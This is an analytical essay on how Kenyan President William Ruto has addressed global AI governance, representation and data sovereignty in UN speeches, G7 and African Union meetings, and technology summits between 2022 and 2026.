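# William Ruto's statements on global AI governance at international forums

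## Ruto, Kenya and the bodies that make AI rules

William Ruto has been President of Kenya since September 2022. In February 2024 the African Union also made him its Champion on Institutional Reform, succeeding Paul Kagame of Rwanda, who had led the reform work since 2016. In *Opening Remarks by His Excellency William Samoei Ruto*, he described the job as restructuring the union's remaining organs and studying how the union should divide its work with Africa's regional blocs and member states. He still held the post in February 2026, when he gave the union's Assembly a report. In it, he asked five experts to draft a common African foreign policy, according to *Kenya's President Ruto proposes an African foreign policy for repositioning Africa* (Dersso, 2026). The role gives him standing to talk about how Africa represents itself, but no particular authority over AI.

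Ruto's complaint about AI is part of a wider one. At the UN in September 2026, he argued that institutions dating from 1945 must give Africa a permanent voice, as allAfrica's *Ruto Challenges Post-War Global Order* (2026) records. The Security Council is a clear target for that demand, but it is much harder to identify one for AI because no single body governs the technology worldwide.

Global AI governance is spread across many overlapping documents. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) refers to hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles from governments, companies and international organisations, none of them both global and comprehensive. Compliance is often voluntary. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that consolidation would be premature and that scattered efforts suit a technology that changes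 this fast. The Advisory Body stopped short of recommending a world AI agency, partly because it found little support among governments for an expensive new organisation. So a government that wants influence over AI rules has to seek it in several bodies with different participants.

### Who has a seat

Of these bodies, the UN includes the most countries. According to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres set up the Advisory Body in October 2023 with 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists six of them under African countries. One is James Manyika, a senior Google executive listed under Zimbabwe, which is a good reason not to read the list as a set of national delegations.

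In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. The Pact is non-binding, as Just Security points out, but the Compact committed governments to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance. The General Assembly set out how both would work in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

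The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve until February 2029 and publish a yearly assessment of the evidence. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists experts from eight African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. It lists none from Kenya, although Kenya helped negotiate the panel's creation. The Assembly no longer had consensus when it appointed the experts in February 2026, voting 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

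The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the forum closest to what African leaders have asked for. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, launched it on 25 September 2025. Baerbock (2025) said in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* that its purpose was to give every country a voice in shaping the technology. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 member states were entitled to take part alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* quotes Guterres as saying at the opening, "For the first time, every country has a seat."

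The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. Its Estonian co-chair said the aim was to understand differences better and find areas of agreement, which falls far short of writing rules. It may also be short-lived. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Dialogue's present mandate covers just one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, sent a working-level official to Geneva.

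The G7, by contrast, has few members but a great deal of influence. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the country hosting the yearly summit decides which outsiders to invite. For the June 2026 summit at Évian, France invited Kenya, India, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries, along with the heads of several AI companies. Partners can speak and lobby, but the seven members issue the declarations, and next year's host can invite different countries.

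Every African state has a seat in the African Union. The AU's main text on AI is the Continental AI Strategy, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates to July 2024. The strategy sets out shared priorities and leaves legislation to each government. It can help African states take a common position to other forums, but it has no authority over American companies or the Chinese government.

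### The 118 countries

The most useful figures for Ruto's case come from the Advisory Body's 2024 report, which checked which countries had endorsed each of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. The seven were the OECD AI principles, the G20 AI principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the UN's 54 African members, but none of the 29 countries in the group made up of Western Europe and its close allies.

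The figure is correct, but it measures absence from the groups that set the early agenda, not from every discussion of AI. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have taken part in all seven. The sample also left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, where poorer countries did have a say. Membership of the African Union did not count as participation either.

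Kenya is not one of the 118. The UK government listed it among the countries at Bletchley in 2023, and Kenya's minister was a party to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). When Ruto speaks about exclusion, he speaks for a continent that is mostly excluded, although Kenya itself has had some access since 2023.

Since the count, the UN has given all 193 states a place to talk, and smaller groupings have multiplied. By August 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up a China-led World AI Cooperation Organization, and Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and mineral supply chains, had 24 signatories. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a July 2026 discussion in which some participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape the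 direction of AI governance, while others found it abstract. Both views can be right, because far more countries can now take part in the talks, but their influence over decisions has probably changed much less.

### One hospital scan, three questions

Three terms recur in the speeches and are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical example, a hospital in Kisumu, in western Kenya, sends chest scans to a foreign company. The company's AI model, running in a data centre in Europe, marks suspected tumours and sends back a report.

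Control of the scans is a matter of data sovereignty, meaning a country's legal and practical control over data about its people, including where the data are stored and who may use them. A country can have legal control without practical control. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 puts conditions on sending personal data abroad, but once the scans are on the company's servers, a regulator in Nairobi would struggle to find out whether they helped to train the next model. *AI sovereignty in Kenya* (Ndemo and Ragnet, 2025) calls for sensitive health, financial and government data to stay inside the country. Bitange Ndemo is Kenya's ambassador to Belgium and the European Union, so the idea has some official support.

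Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI systems. Even if the scans stayed in Kenya, the server in Nairobi might belong to the same foreign company. Tanner and colleagues cite figures from the UN's scientific panel that put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. Training a large model takes far more compute than reading one scan, so Kenya could run medical models at home long before it could build them. The Advisory Body proposed a fund that might pay for shared facilities to train small and medium-sized models, for instance to advise farmers in their own language, but it warned that more compute might not always be the answer.

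Digital inclusion means giving people the connections, devices, skills and services they need to take part in the digital economy. For a patient in Kisumu, it depends on whether the clinic's connection can carry a scan and whether anyone on the ward can tell when the report is wrong. Kenya's own programme is mostly about access. Githinji's *Kenya advancing policies for optimal deployment of artificial intelligence* lists 100,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, 25,000 public Wi-Fi hotspots and 1,450 village digital hubs.

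Access to AI services is separate from local computing capacity, so a leader who calls for inclusion has not, by that call alone, asked for chips. Every clinic in Kenya could use a foreign model while the country had no compute and little control over its data. A data centre outside Nairobi, meanwhile, could be used mainly by customers in Frankfurt.

### Kenya at the negotiating table

Kenya's main link to the UN process is Philip Thigo. He sat on the Advisory Body, where the UN listed him as an adviser at the Government of Kenya, and he is now Special Envoy on Technology in the president's office, according to ECOSOC's *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo* (2025).

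Kenya made its largest contribution in 2025, in the talks that set the terms of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Mwaniki (2025) reports in *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* that Kenya negotiated for the G77 and China, the 134-member bloc through which developing countries bargain together at the UN. Thigo described the outcome in grand terms, presenting the global South as an "influential architect" of AI governance (Wanja, *Kenya leads Global South to historic UN Consensus on AI Governance*). The bloc's own statement is a better guide to Kenya's role. The Group of 77 (2025) first thanked Costa Rica and Spain, which had steered the talks between all member states, and then thanked Kenya's delegation. Diplomats give thanks easily, but these thanks carry some weight because they came from the governments Kenya had represented.

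Kenya led the bloc's negotiations on one subject, but it did not lead the bloc as a whole. Iraq delivered the statement of the Group of 77 (2025) when the Dialogue opened in September 2025. Reports such as People Daily's *Kenya assumes leadership of UN's G77+China bloc* can confuse readers, because the post that Kenya took up in July 2025 was at the UN Environment Programme in Nairobi, not in the New York talks on AI. Kenya did use its Nairobi connection. In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI that Kenya had championed, according to *Kenya takes global lead as Amb. Philip Thigo champions Africa's role* (Orwongo, 2025).

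In March 2025, Kenya's government launched a National AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030, whose pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation.

Margaret Ndung'u, then Kenya's minister for information and communications, set out the country's position at a UN side event in 2024. She said that much of the global debate concerns the risks of cutting-edge systems, but that many developing countries "cannot govern what you do not have, produce, or fully understand". She wanted work on safety and access to proceed together. Her emphasis on access is common among governments, which were the only group of participants in the consultations before Geneva to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

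### Whose words are they?

Ndung'u's sentence is evidence of her ministry's policy. Although she served in Ruto's cabinet and he never disowned the sentence, it cannot show how much he cares about the subject or what he would give up for it. The same problem comes up constantly in coverage of Kenya and AI. For example, Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future* (2025) quotes the next minister, William Kabogo, on cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and Thigo on shared control of the technology. It mentions Ruto only as the future co-host of a conference on financing.

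Ruto's speeches are the best evidence of his position. Staff no doubt draft them, but he chooses to deliver them, and we can infer something about his priorities from what he leaves out of a fifteen-minute address. A full text is more reliable than a news report here, because a reporter paraphrasing him can easily change "digital technology" to "AI".

Summit declarations are the weakest evidence of the three. Ministers from Kenya and 26 other countries agreed to the Seoul statement, as did the European Union, so its wording is what all of them could accept. A government can sometimes record an objection, as Morocco did with a reservation in the Assembly decisions that the African Union (2026) published, but the lack of a reservation shows only that a government could tolerate the text. A declaration is better evidence of Ruto's position when it repeats a specific request he had already made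 in his own name.

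## The United Nations speeches and the demand for representation

Every September, heads of state and government address the UN General Assembly in a session called the general debate. In his five speeches there as president, Ruto has talked mostly about war, debt, climate change and who runs the world's institutions, and has hardly mentioned AI.

In his first UN General Assembly speech, about a week after taking office, Ruto (2022) asked for partnerships to build digital infrastructure in developing countries and to close the "yawning digital divide" between the global South and everyone else. He did not mention AI, but this means little because ChatGPT was not released until two months later. A year later, *Multilateralism on Trial* (Ruto, 2023) covered Haiti, debt, carbon taxes and credit ratings, and mentioned technology only in passing, as something that could earn investors good returns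 in Africa. Timing is a weaker explanation here, since ChatGPT was already public.

The UN's website has two versions of Ruto's 2024 speech, both dated 26 September. In the longer one, *Statement by His Excellency William S. Ruto*, Ruto (2024) attributes new challenges for arms control to technologies such as "artificial intelligence in the military domain and autonomous weapons systems". In the shorter one, which has the same title and the usual warning to check it against delivery, he blames only "advanced technologies". His office also published the longer wording, as *National Statement by His Excellency William Samoei Ruto* (2024). Capital FM's news story from that day, *Ruto Slams UN Security Council as 'Undemocratic'* (2024), describes conflicts as "battlegrounds" for armed factions, a phrase that appears only in the longer version. Reporters therefore probably had the longer text,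 but Ruto may have read out the shorter one. If so, he never delivered his only general debate remark on military AI, though it is still official Kenyan policy on paper.

In *Statement by His Excellency William S. Ruto*, Ruto (2025) named AI once, at the end of a list of sectors in which Kenya is preparing for climate change, after agriculture, energy and sustainable mining. He did not explain the connection. Near the start he had warned that technological disruption "outpaces governance", which sounds like the opening of an argument about AI rules, but he moved on to the UN's funding crisis. He spoke on 24 September 2025 and did not mention the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which launched the next day and whose terms Kenya had helped to negotiate for the developing countries.

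The evidence for the speech of 23 September 2026 is news coverage. allAfrica's *Equality 'Ends At the Doors of the Security Council'* (2026), a UN News report, covers the Council, interest rates and a planned $16 billion oil refinery in Lamu, but does not mention AI. Neither does allAfrica's *Ruto Warns UN Double Standards Are Eroding Trust in Global Order* (2026), which came from Capital FM in Nairobi. Ruto may still have mentioned AI, since a news story would not have included a passing phrase like the one from 2025, but it was probably not a main theme. UN News' *The Takeaway* (2026), another summary of the same day's debate, highlighted Spanish prime minister Pedro Sánchez's call for strict AI regulation.

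| General debate speech | Mentions of AI | In what connection | Other remarks on technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2022 | 0 | None | Digital infrastructure for developing countries; the digital divide |
| 21 September 2023 | 0 | None | Technology as an investment in Africa |
| 26 September 2024, longer text | 1 | Military AI as a challenge for arms control | African clean energy for data centres |
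| 26 September 2024, shorter text | 0 | None | "Advanced technologies" as a challenge for arms control; misinformation on social media; African clean energy for data centres |
| 24 September 2025 | 1 | A list of sectors adapting to climate change | Technological disruption "outpaces governance" |
| 23 September 2026 | None in the news reports | Unknown | None in the news reports |

Ruto gave AI at most half a sentence at the 2024 Assembly. Word counts are a crude measure of interest, but other leaders also appeared more concerned with the subject. According to Just Security, Guterres called AI one of two existential threats, Joe Biden spoke of its "profound risks", and President Gabriel Boric of Chile reminded delegates of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics.

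### Two sentences at the Summit of the Future

Ruto's most direct remark about AI at the UN came on 22 September 2024, four days before the general debate speech, at the Summit of the Future. The summit adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact. In *Remarks by His Excellency Hon. Dr. William Samoei Ruto* (Ruto, 2024), he said that the pace of technology, "particularly with AI, is widening the global digital divide". He added that Africa "holds critical resources for the tech revolution" but gets disproportionately little in return.

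That is all he said on the subject. The two sentences come between a tree-planting scheme and the Kenyan police mission in Haiti, and he attached no request to them. News coverage made them sound more important. Murimi (2024), in *Ruto warns of AI inequity as Africa faces widening digital divide*, reported that Ruto had spoken at the General Assembly. He did speak in its hall, but the description could lead readers to the wrong speech. Murimi also wrote that Ruto called for targeted investments to bridge the divide. In the prepared text, Ruto lists bridging it among the things that a better system of cooperation should do, but he asks for no investment, so either he departed from the text or Murimi added the call. The president's press office left the AI remark out of its release on the speech, which ran as Capital Ethiopia's *President Ruto calls for reforms in the United Nations (UN) Security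 Council*.

Ruto spoke at a second summit session that Sunday, on transforming global governance. Ruto (2024), in *Remarks by His Excellency William Samoei Ruto*, talked about money and warned that the widening gap between rich and poor countries was becoming "a form of development apartheid". He did not ask for a part in making AI rules, though the session would have been a natural place to do so.

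He did not say which critical resources he meant, but he was probably referring to minerals. He had listed critical minerals among Africa's strengths in 2023, and allAfrica reports that in September 2026 he told African countries to stop exporting raw materials and make their resources "the beginning of African industry". If so, his complaint is about trade, since African mines supply materials for the technology industry while most of the profit is made elsewhere. A seat on a body that writes AI rules would not by itself bring refineries or chip factories to the continent.

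In his 2024 general debate speech, Ruto offered clean and affordable African electricity to energy-intensive industries, including data centres, mineral processing and manufacturing. He said the world had added 500 gigawatts of renewable power in 2023, with Africa adding less than 3, or under 1%. He offered data centres the electricity they need but set no conditions on who should use their computers.

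### From 54 states to legitimacy

Ruto's argument about representation, which concerns the Security Council, is far more developed than anything he has said at the UN about AI. The Council has 15 members. Ten serve two-year terms, and five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can each veto a decision.

Ruto points out that Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 member states, more than a quarter, but no permanent seat on the Security Council. He also argues that Africa has a large stake in the Council's decisions. In 2025 he said that African conflicts take up most of its agenda, that African countries supply some of the largest peacekeeping contingents, and that they bear "the heaviest costs of instability". He attributes Africa's lack of a permanent seat to an arrangement that dates from 1945, when much of the continent was under colonial rule.

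Ruto also argues that this unfairness undermines the UN's legitimacy. He said in 2025 that "you cannot claim to be the United Nations" while disregarding 54 nations. People who have no part in a decision have less reason to accept it, so the Council loses authority even when its decisions are sensible. He therefore calls reform necessary for the UN's own survival and denies that it would be a favour to Africa. As early as 2022, he said that the UN's "relevance, legitimacy and moral authority" would remain deficient until it reformed the Council.

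Ruto somewhat overstated Africa's exclusion from the Security Council. African states serve as elected members, but none has a permanent seat or a veto. In 2024 he said the Council "excludes 54 African countries", in a speech that also congratulated Somalia on its coming two-year term. Kenya was a member when he spoke in 2022.

Ruto's position on the veto is harder to defend. In 2024 he found it unacceptable that one country could block the rest, and a year later he asked for two permanent African seats "with full rights, including the veto", plus two more elected seats. Giving two African states a veto would leave the other 52 as unequal as before. The common position that the African Union agreed in 2005 partly answers this objection because, as allAfrica explains, African countries claim the veto only if it is kept at all. Ruto could also argue that the two new members would act for the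 whole continent, but that argument depends on whether the African Union could make them do so.

His historical comparison does not quite fit either. In 2025 he cited the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, as a warning about institutions that lose legitimacy. By his own account, though, the League failed because the United States never joined, other great powers came and went, and it had no means of enforcement. These were failures to bind powerful states, which more seats for weaker countries would not have fixed.

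### The Rome lecture

On 21 April 2026, Ruto gave a public lecture titled "Kenya: A Country Looking to the Future" at the LUISS School of Government in Rome. He had more time than in a UN speech, and the text runs to 76 numbered paragraphs, but he still did not mention AI by name.

*Statement by His Excellency Hon. William Samoei Ruto* (Ruto, 2026) contains all the elements of an argument about AI. In the fifth paragraph, Ruto said that governance systems could not keep pace with technology. Shortly afterwards he said that an innovative state "does not merely regulate technology; it harnesses it". He praised Kenya's mobile money service, M-Pesa, and promised to more than triple the country's electricity capacity within seven years, partly to adopt modern technology. Near the end he returned to the 54 African countries whose voice is missing from "the highest levels of decision-making on global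 peace, security, and development", and called a permanent seat necessary for the UN's legitimacy. He did not connect his remarks on technology with those on representation, which are more than fifty paragraphs apart.

In Rome, Ruto added an argument about conduct, saying that the powers entrusted with preventing aggression "are themselves the accused". This is a better reason to distrust the present permanent members than to create new ones, since it gives no assurance that new members would behave well.

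### Who extends the argument to AI?

Judging by these texts, people other than Ruto connect AI to the demand for representation at the UN. Korir Sing'oei, the principal secretary at Kenya's foreign ministry, published a newspaper article explaining Ruto's 2025 speech in the same week. In *Africa's inclusion indispensable to a just and effective global order*, Sing'oei (2025) listed pandemics, artificial intelligence, cross-border crime and cyber threats as problems that no country can solve alone, and said they require "inclusive, representative, and responsive" institutions. The corresponding passage in Ruto's speech lists multiplying conflicts, climate change and inequality, but not AI.

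A report carried by allAfrica described the theme of Ruto's 2026 speech as who gets to shape the rules of the international system and who bears the consequences. This paraphrase, which could serve as a slogan for African demands on AI, is the reporter's. Ruto's own words were about whether "the institutions that govern our common future" would live up to the equality they proclaim. He was talking about the Security Council and the development banks, though the phrase could also cover an AI body.

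Ruto has extended his demand for representation to finance. In 2025 he said that wealthy countries dominate the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. As an example of the harm, he said that when the fund last created and distributed new reserve assets among its members, 64% went to wealthy countries with little need of them and 2.4% to the poorest. He proposed making both institutions independent of their main shareholders. But in the general debate speeches whose texts are public, he has never named an AI body that Africa is missing from, explained what Africa loses as a result, or said what he would change.

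The 2022 speech contains an even closer model. Ruto complained that poorer countries had waited for Covid-19 vaccines while supply chains operated without regard to their needs. He called it immoral to run such programmes through unequal structures. Advanced chips are also scarce, expensive and made elsewhere, so the comparison was easy to make.

At the 2026 G7 summit, Ruto asked for a part in making AI rules, so he clearly accepts that the demand for representation extends to AI, but he hasn't argued for this at the UN.

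### Does it work for AI?

Whether the argument for representation holds depends on the body. It fails for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance because every member state may take part. The obstacles there are expertise and money. A small foreign ministry has to find somebody who can follow a technical discussion about testing AI models, pay for the trip to Geneva or New York, and spare that person from other work. Ruto's League of Nations story is more useful here than in its original setting. The Dialogue is open to all member states but has no power to compel them, and Washington has shown little interest in it. Ruto attributes the League's failure to roughly the same problems.

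The G7 has no African member states, so the charge of exclusion is accurate. It is harder to show that this makes the G7 illegitimate. Ruto can accuse the UN of breaking its promise because the UN claims to speak for all nations, but the G7 makes no such claim. He would need a different principle, such as that people who have to live with a decision should have a say in it. Many would find that attractive, but it is broad enough to apply equally to board decisions at an AI company in San Francisco.

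In 2023 Ruto attacked "exclusive clubs constituted to maintain the status quo" and said that they undermine the UN. He named none, but almost any definition would include the G7, which he attended as a guest three years later. He could sensibly attend a club he would rather see closed, but asking for a say in its rules is harder to reconcile with the 2023 speech, which implied that such decisions belong at the UN.

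The argument applies most easily to military AI, because the Security Council is involved in that area. The Council has held a high-level open debate on AI, and a UN transcript lists the Council's potential role among the topics for discussion. If the Council ever acts on autonomous weapons, Africa's lack of permanent seats will matter directly. However, two African vetoes could only block measures that African governments disliked. They could not impose limits on American, Chinese or Russian weapons, because those three countries could veto them.

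Kenya has meanwhile had some success on military AI in the General Assembly, where every country has one vote and Kenya needs no permanent seat. Twenty days after the 2024 speech, it was the only African country among the 22 sponsors of a draft resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). Diplomats usually prepare such texts well ahead, so Ruto's sentence probably reflected work already under way. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life cycle, and the draft also mentioned bridging the divides between countries in this field. According to the United Nations, the Assembly's disarmament committee passed the draft by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and Ethiopia among six abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December. But the resolution is not binding, and Russia,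 which opposed it, has a large army and is at war.

### A seat without the means to use it

Sceptics can reply that a formal seat is of little use to a government without the staff, money and technical knowledge to use it. Ruto's account of Haiti supports them, although he told it for another purpose. Kenya offered in 2023 to lead a security mission there, and the Security Council authorised it even though Kenya no longer had a seat on the Council. In 2025 Ruto reported that the mission was short of money and equipment and had operated with less than 40% of its authorised personnel. AI forums could easily treat African governments the same way, letting them speak but providing no money for engineers.

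Ruto acknowledged to the UN General Assembly in 2026 that "reform abroad cannot substitute for accountability at home", according to allAfrica. He was referring to debt, weak institutions and corruption, but a data protection office with too few technical staff is also a domestic problem.

The sceptics' reply has limits. A seat makes it easier for governments to ask for the training and equipment they lack, and lets them pool what they have. When Kenya negotiated for the G77 and China in 2025, most of the bloc's members did not need their own AI specialist in the room. Pooling works for drafting a text in New York, but a regulator will need its own specialists to find out what a foreign company did with citizens' medical scans.

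## Technology summits and African Union meetings, 2023 to 2026

Ruto talks about technology much more at industry events than at the UN, mainly as a source of investment and jobs. On 28 September 2023, a week after his second general debate speech, he spoke at the tenth anniversary of IBM's research laboratory in Nairobi, the company's first in Africa. In *Speech during the IBM Research-Africa Labs 10th Anniversary Celebrations* (Ruto, 2023), he mentioned AI once, as an aid to medical diagnosis, fraud detection and farming.

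Ruto asked IBM to give more Kenyans a free route to PhD-level qualifications and to open its laboratory to Kenyan universities and ministries. He also praised the company's cloud services for helping government agencies "secure their data by migrating to the cloud". He did not ask which country the servers would be in or whose courts would have jurisdiction over them, which are basic questions of data sovereignty.

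### "Fear of the unknown"

Ruto said more about AI on 13 February 2024 at the World Governments Summit, a yearly gathering of officials and executives in Dubai. "All change produces its winners and losers," he said in *Remarks at the World Governments Summit in Dubai* (Ruto, 2024), and he blamed the computer age for "a mass extinction of professions and ways of life". He accepted that people could use new technology in antisocial ways and that reckless experiments with unsafe or unsound technology could do harm. He did not name any danger specific to AI or propose any specific help for the losers.

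The speech is best known for the phrase "fear of the unknown," which the press narrowed to AI. Otieno (2024), in *Ruto urges world leaders to embrace technology*, reported Ruto as warning that this fear was behind most resistance to AI. In the official text, he applies the phrase to innovation in general, shortly after a list that includes robotics and automation as well as AI.

His main example was M-Pesa. When the phone company Safaricom launched it, Kenya's banks protested that Safaricom was banking without a licence. The government let the service go ahead, and Ruto said it now handled $1.2 billion a day for 61 million customers in eight countries. He concluded that governments should "encourage and champion change" and never let possible harms block solutions to pressing needs.

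M-Pesa is good evidence that regulators should not protect established companies. It is a weaker guide to regulating AI, because M-Pesa's loudest critics were competitors, and customers soon notice missing money, whereas people may never learn why an AI model rejected their loan application.

However, Ruto said that a framework for deploying AI was urgent because of young people like Brian Kipchumba, a diploma student from the village of Kaiboi who works for a German AI company from his laptop. He also suggested that "a dedicated multilateral agency" could anchor collective action, which went further than anything he has said about AI in his UN speeches. But he described the agency's subject as how humanity will flourish on a thriving planet, which could cover almost anything, and he did not say who would run it. He did not repeat the proposal at the Summit of the Future seven months later.

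### Three Connected Africa Summits

Kenya's ICT Authority, the state agency for information technology, organises the Connected Africa Summit. Ruto opened the 2024 summit in Nairobi on 22 April with a speech about internet access. He said that only 36% of Africans were online and that fixed broadband reached about 5%, according to The Mount Kenya Times' *Ruto Urges Global Players To Bet On Africa And Youth* (2024).

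Ruto told companies and investors that Africa was the best investment they could make. He asked African governments to pool resources and harmonise their strategies, and he wanted more partnerships like the World Bank's $2.8 billion of digital projects on the continent. In Kenya Yearbook's *Ruto calls for close African countries' cooperation to boost connectivity* (2024), a government account of the opening, only his principal secretary for ICT, John Tanui, mentions AI. Ruto mentioned AI in June, in *Statement during the 2024 Korea-Africa Summit* (Ruto, 2024), when he listed it among South Korea's strengths and asked for far more technology transfer.

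The 2025 Connected Africa Summit took place in Diani, on the Kenyan coast. William Kabogo, the ICT minister, opened it and told delegates that AI would shape Africa's digital future (Mwende, *Connected Africa Summit 2025 Opens in Diani*, 2025). The summit's website lists Ruto first among the speakers but does not quote him. Cynthia Karuri Kropac, a Safaricom executive, said that "African data must stay in Africa." Safaricom was investing in local data infrastructure, according to CIO Africa's *Tech Experts* (2025), so it would probably profit from such a rule.

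In 2026 Deputy President Kithure Kindiki opened the summit. Ruto spoke on 29 April, after hosting visiting ministers at State House, and said that Kenya's efforts to connect the continent rested on "a unified and borderless digital market" for Africa's 1.5 billion people. In such a market, digital services, payments and data cross national borders under common rules, so a software company in Lusaka could sell in Dakar without learning a new set of rules.

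Ruto offered Kenya as the model. Dawan Africa (2026) reports his claim that the government had put nearly 30,000 services online, up from 320 three years earlier, and that this had saved people trips to offices and raised revenue. The growth is hard to interpret. In September 2023 he told the IBM audience that 10,000 services were already available by smartphone, and in Dubai he said more than 80% of services were online, with the rest to follow by the end of 2024. If 10,000 was near 80% of the total, the government has since created many thousands of new services or changed how it counts them. The figure also doesn't measure how many people use the services.

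Other parts of the model are unfinished. Kindiki told the same summit that 382 of the 1,450 planned digital hubs were complete and more than 400 were nearly complete, according to CIO Africa's *Kenya Rallies Africa To Build Its Digital Future At Connected Africa Summit* (2026).

Ruto had been more specific about the market in October 2025, when he became chair of the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a 21-country trade bloc. He asked its members for common standards on e-commerce, data protection, cybersecurity and cross-border payments, as Moyo (2025) reports in *Ruto takes over COMESA chair, calls for digital revolution*. The bloc also launched a platform for paying across borders in local currencies. In *Closing Remarks* (Ruto, 2025), he invited private companies to help build regional data centres and invest in secure cloud services, but did not mention AI.

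### At the African Union

AI has played little or no part in Ruto's African Union diplomacy. On 25 November 2025, he addressed the union's summit with the European Union in Luanda, Angola. *Statement during the 7th AU-EU Summit* (Ruto, 2025) sets out five priorities, including digitalisation, but does not mention AI or the African Union's Continental AI Strategy. He proposed a digital alliance that "secures data", to which Europe would bring "regulatory experience, infrastructure, and ethics" and Africa would bring creativity, youth and a large market. It is odd for a leader who wants Africa to help write the rules to leave regulation and ethics to Europe.

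AI has no obvious place in Ruto's work on African Union reform, though the planned common foreign policy could give it one. At a side event on maternal deaths during the union's February 2026 summit, he invited partners to help put Kenya's mortality data into a National Health Intelligence Platform, according to *Statement during the High-Level Heads of State Side Event* (Ruto). The data is sensitive, and two months earlier a Kenyan court had suspended a health agreement with the United States over the same kind of issue.

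### Who is asking for data sovereignty?

Ruto's own remarks about data mostly concern security and public services. At a Data Privacy Day event in January 2023, he promised rules that would give the state enough information to deliver services without compromising private data. He also warned that criminals must not "hide under data protection", according to the Kenyan presidency's *Ruto*. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *2023 Data Privacy Conference* (2024) summarises him as calling data the currency of the new age and saying the government must protect it from criminals. The threat he described was theft, and he did not mention foreign companies or governments.

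In *Opening Statement during the Africa Forward Summit 2026* (Ruto, 2026), Ruto applied the word "sovereignty" to African finance and to equality between states, but the speech has no passage on data.

People around Ruto have made stronger demands than he has. Philip Thigo, his technology envoy, said before that summit that Africa must control AI infrastructure and develop its own data, compute, talent and governance, according to Uganda Online's *Kenya's Tech Envoy Urges Africa to Build AI Capabilities for True Sovereignty* (2026). Capital FM's *Kindiki urges Kenya and Africa to finance own data systems* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Kindiki urged African countries to pay for their own national data systems "to avoid data dependency". Eliud Owalo called for digital sovereignty when he was ICT minister, according to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Eliud Owalo calls for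 Digital Sovereignty and Data Governance in Africa*.

All three worked under Ruto, and he has probably heard the argument many times. Their statements are good evidence of his government's leanings, but they do not commit him to any limit on where data may go. His favourite digital project, the single market, depends on data moving between countries.

### A lender in Nairobi and a borrower in Kampala

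Suppose a shopkeeper in Kampala applies for a phone loan from a lender in Nairobi. To decide whether to make an offer, the lender checks her identity, mobile-money history and past repayments on its computers in Nairobi, so her data leave Uganda before she borrows anything.

If Uganda required such records to stay in the country, the lender would have to rent servers in Kampala and run its credit model there. It could no longer pool Kenyan and Ugandan records to improve the model, and it might miss a borrower who had defaulted in one country and applied in the other. A company of Safaricom's size could afford this in several countries, but a start-up probably could not.

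The rule would let Uganda's regulator inspect the servers and its courts order the lender to delete a file, and it would bring customers to local data centres. But local storage would not guarantee control. If the lender rented its Kampala servers from an American cloud company, US law could still oblige that company to hand over the data.

Common African rules could give Uganda much of the same control without separate servers. Governments would first have to agree on which data may cross borders. UNECA's *African leaders champion sovereign data* reports that Américo Muchanga, Mozambique's communications minister, has said countries need to classify their data and decide what must stay on their own premises or in sovereign clouds. For example, loan records might leave Uganda while hospital files and the national identity register stayed in the country.

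The lender would then owe the shopkeeper the same duties in both countries, such as using her records only for credit decisions and deleting them after a fixed time. If she complained in Kampala, Uganda's regulator could require its Kenyan counterpart to investigate and impose a fine. The lender would also need permission to send her records outside the common area. The European Union works roughly this way, letting personal data move freely between members and setting conditions on exports.

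Governments could also share data storage. Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes data sovereignty and digital independence* reports the view that this would spare smaller economies the cost of building their own data infrastructure. Ruto's regional data centres would fit this plan, which would keep data in Africa, though not necessarily in their country of origin.

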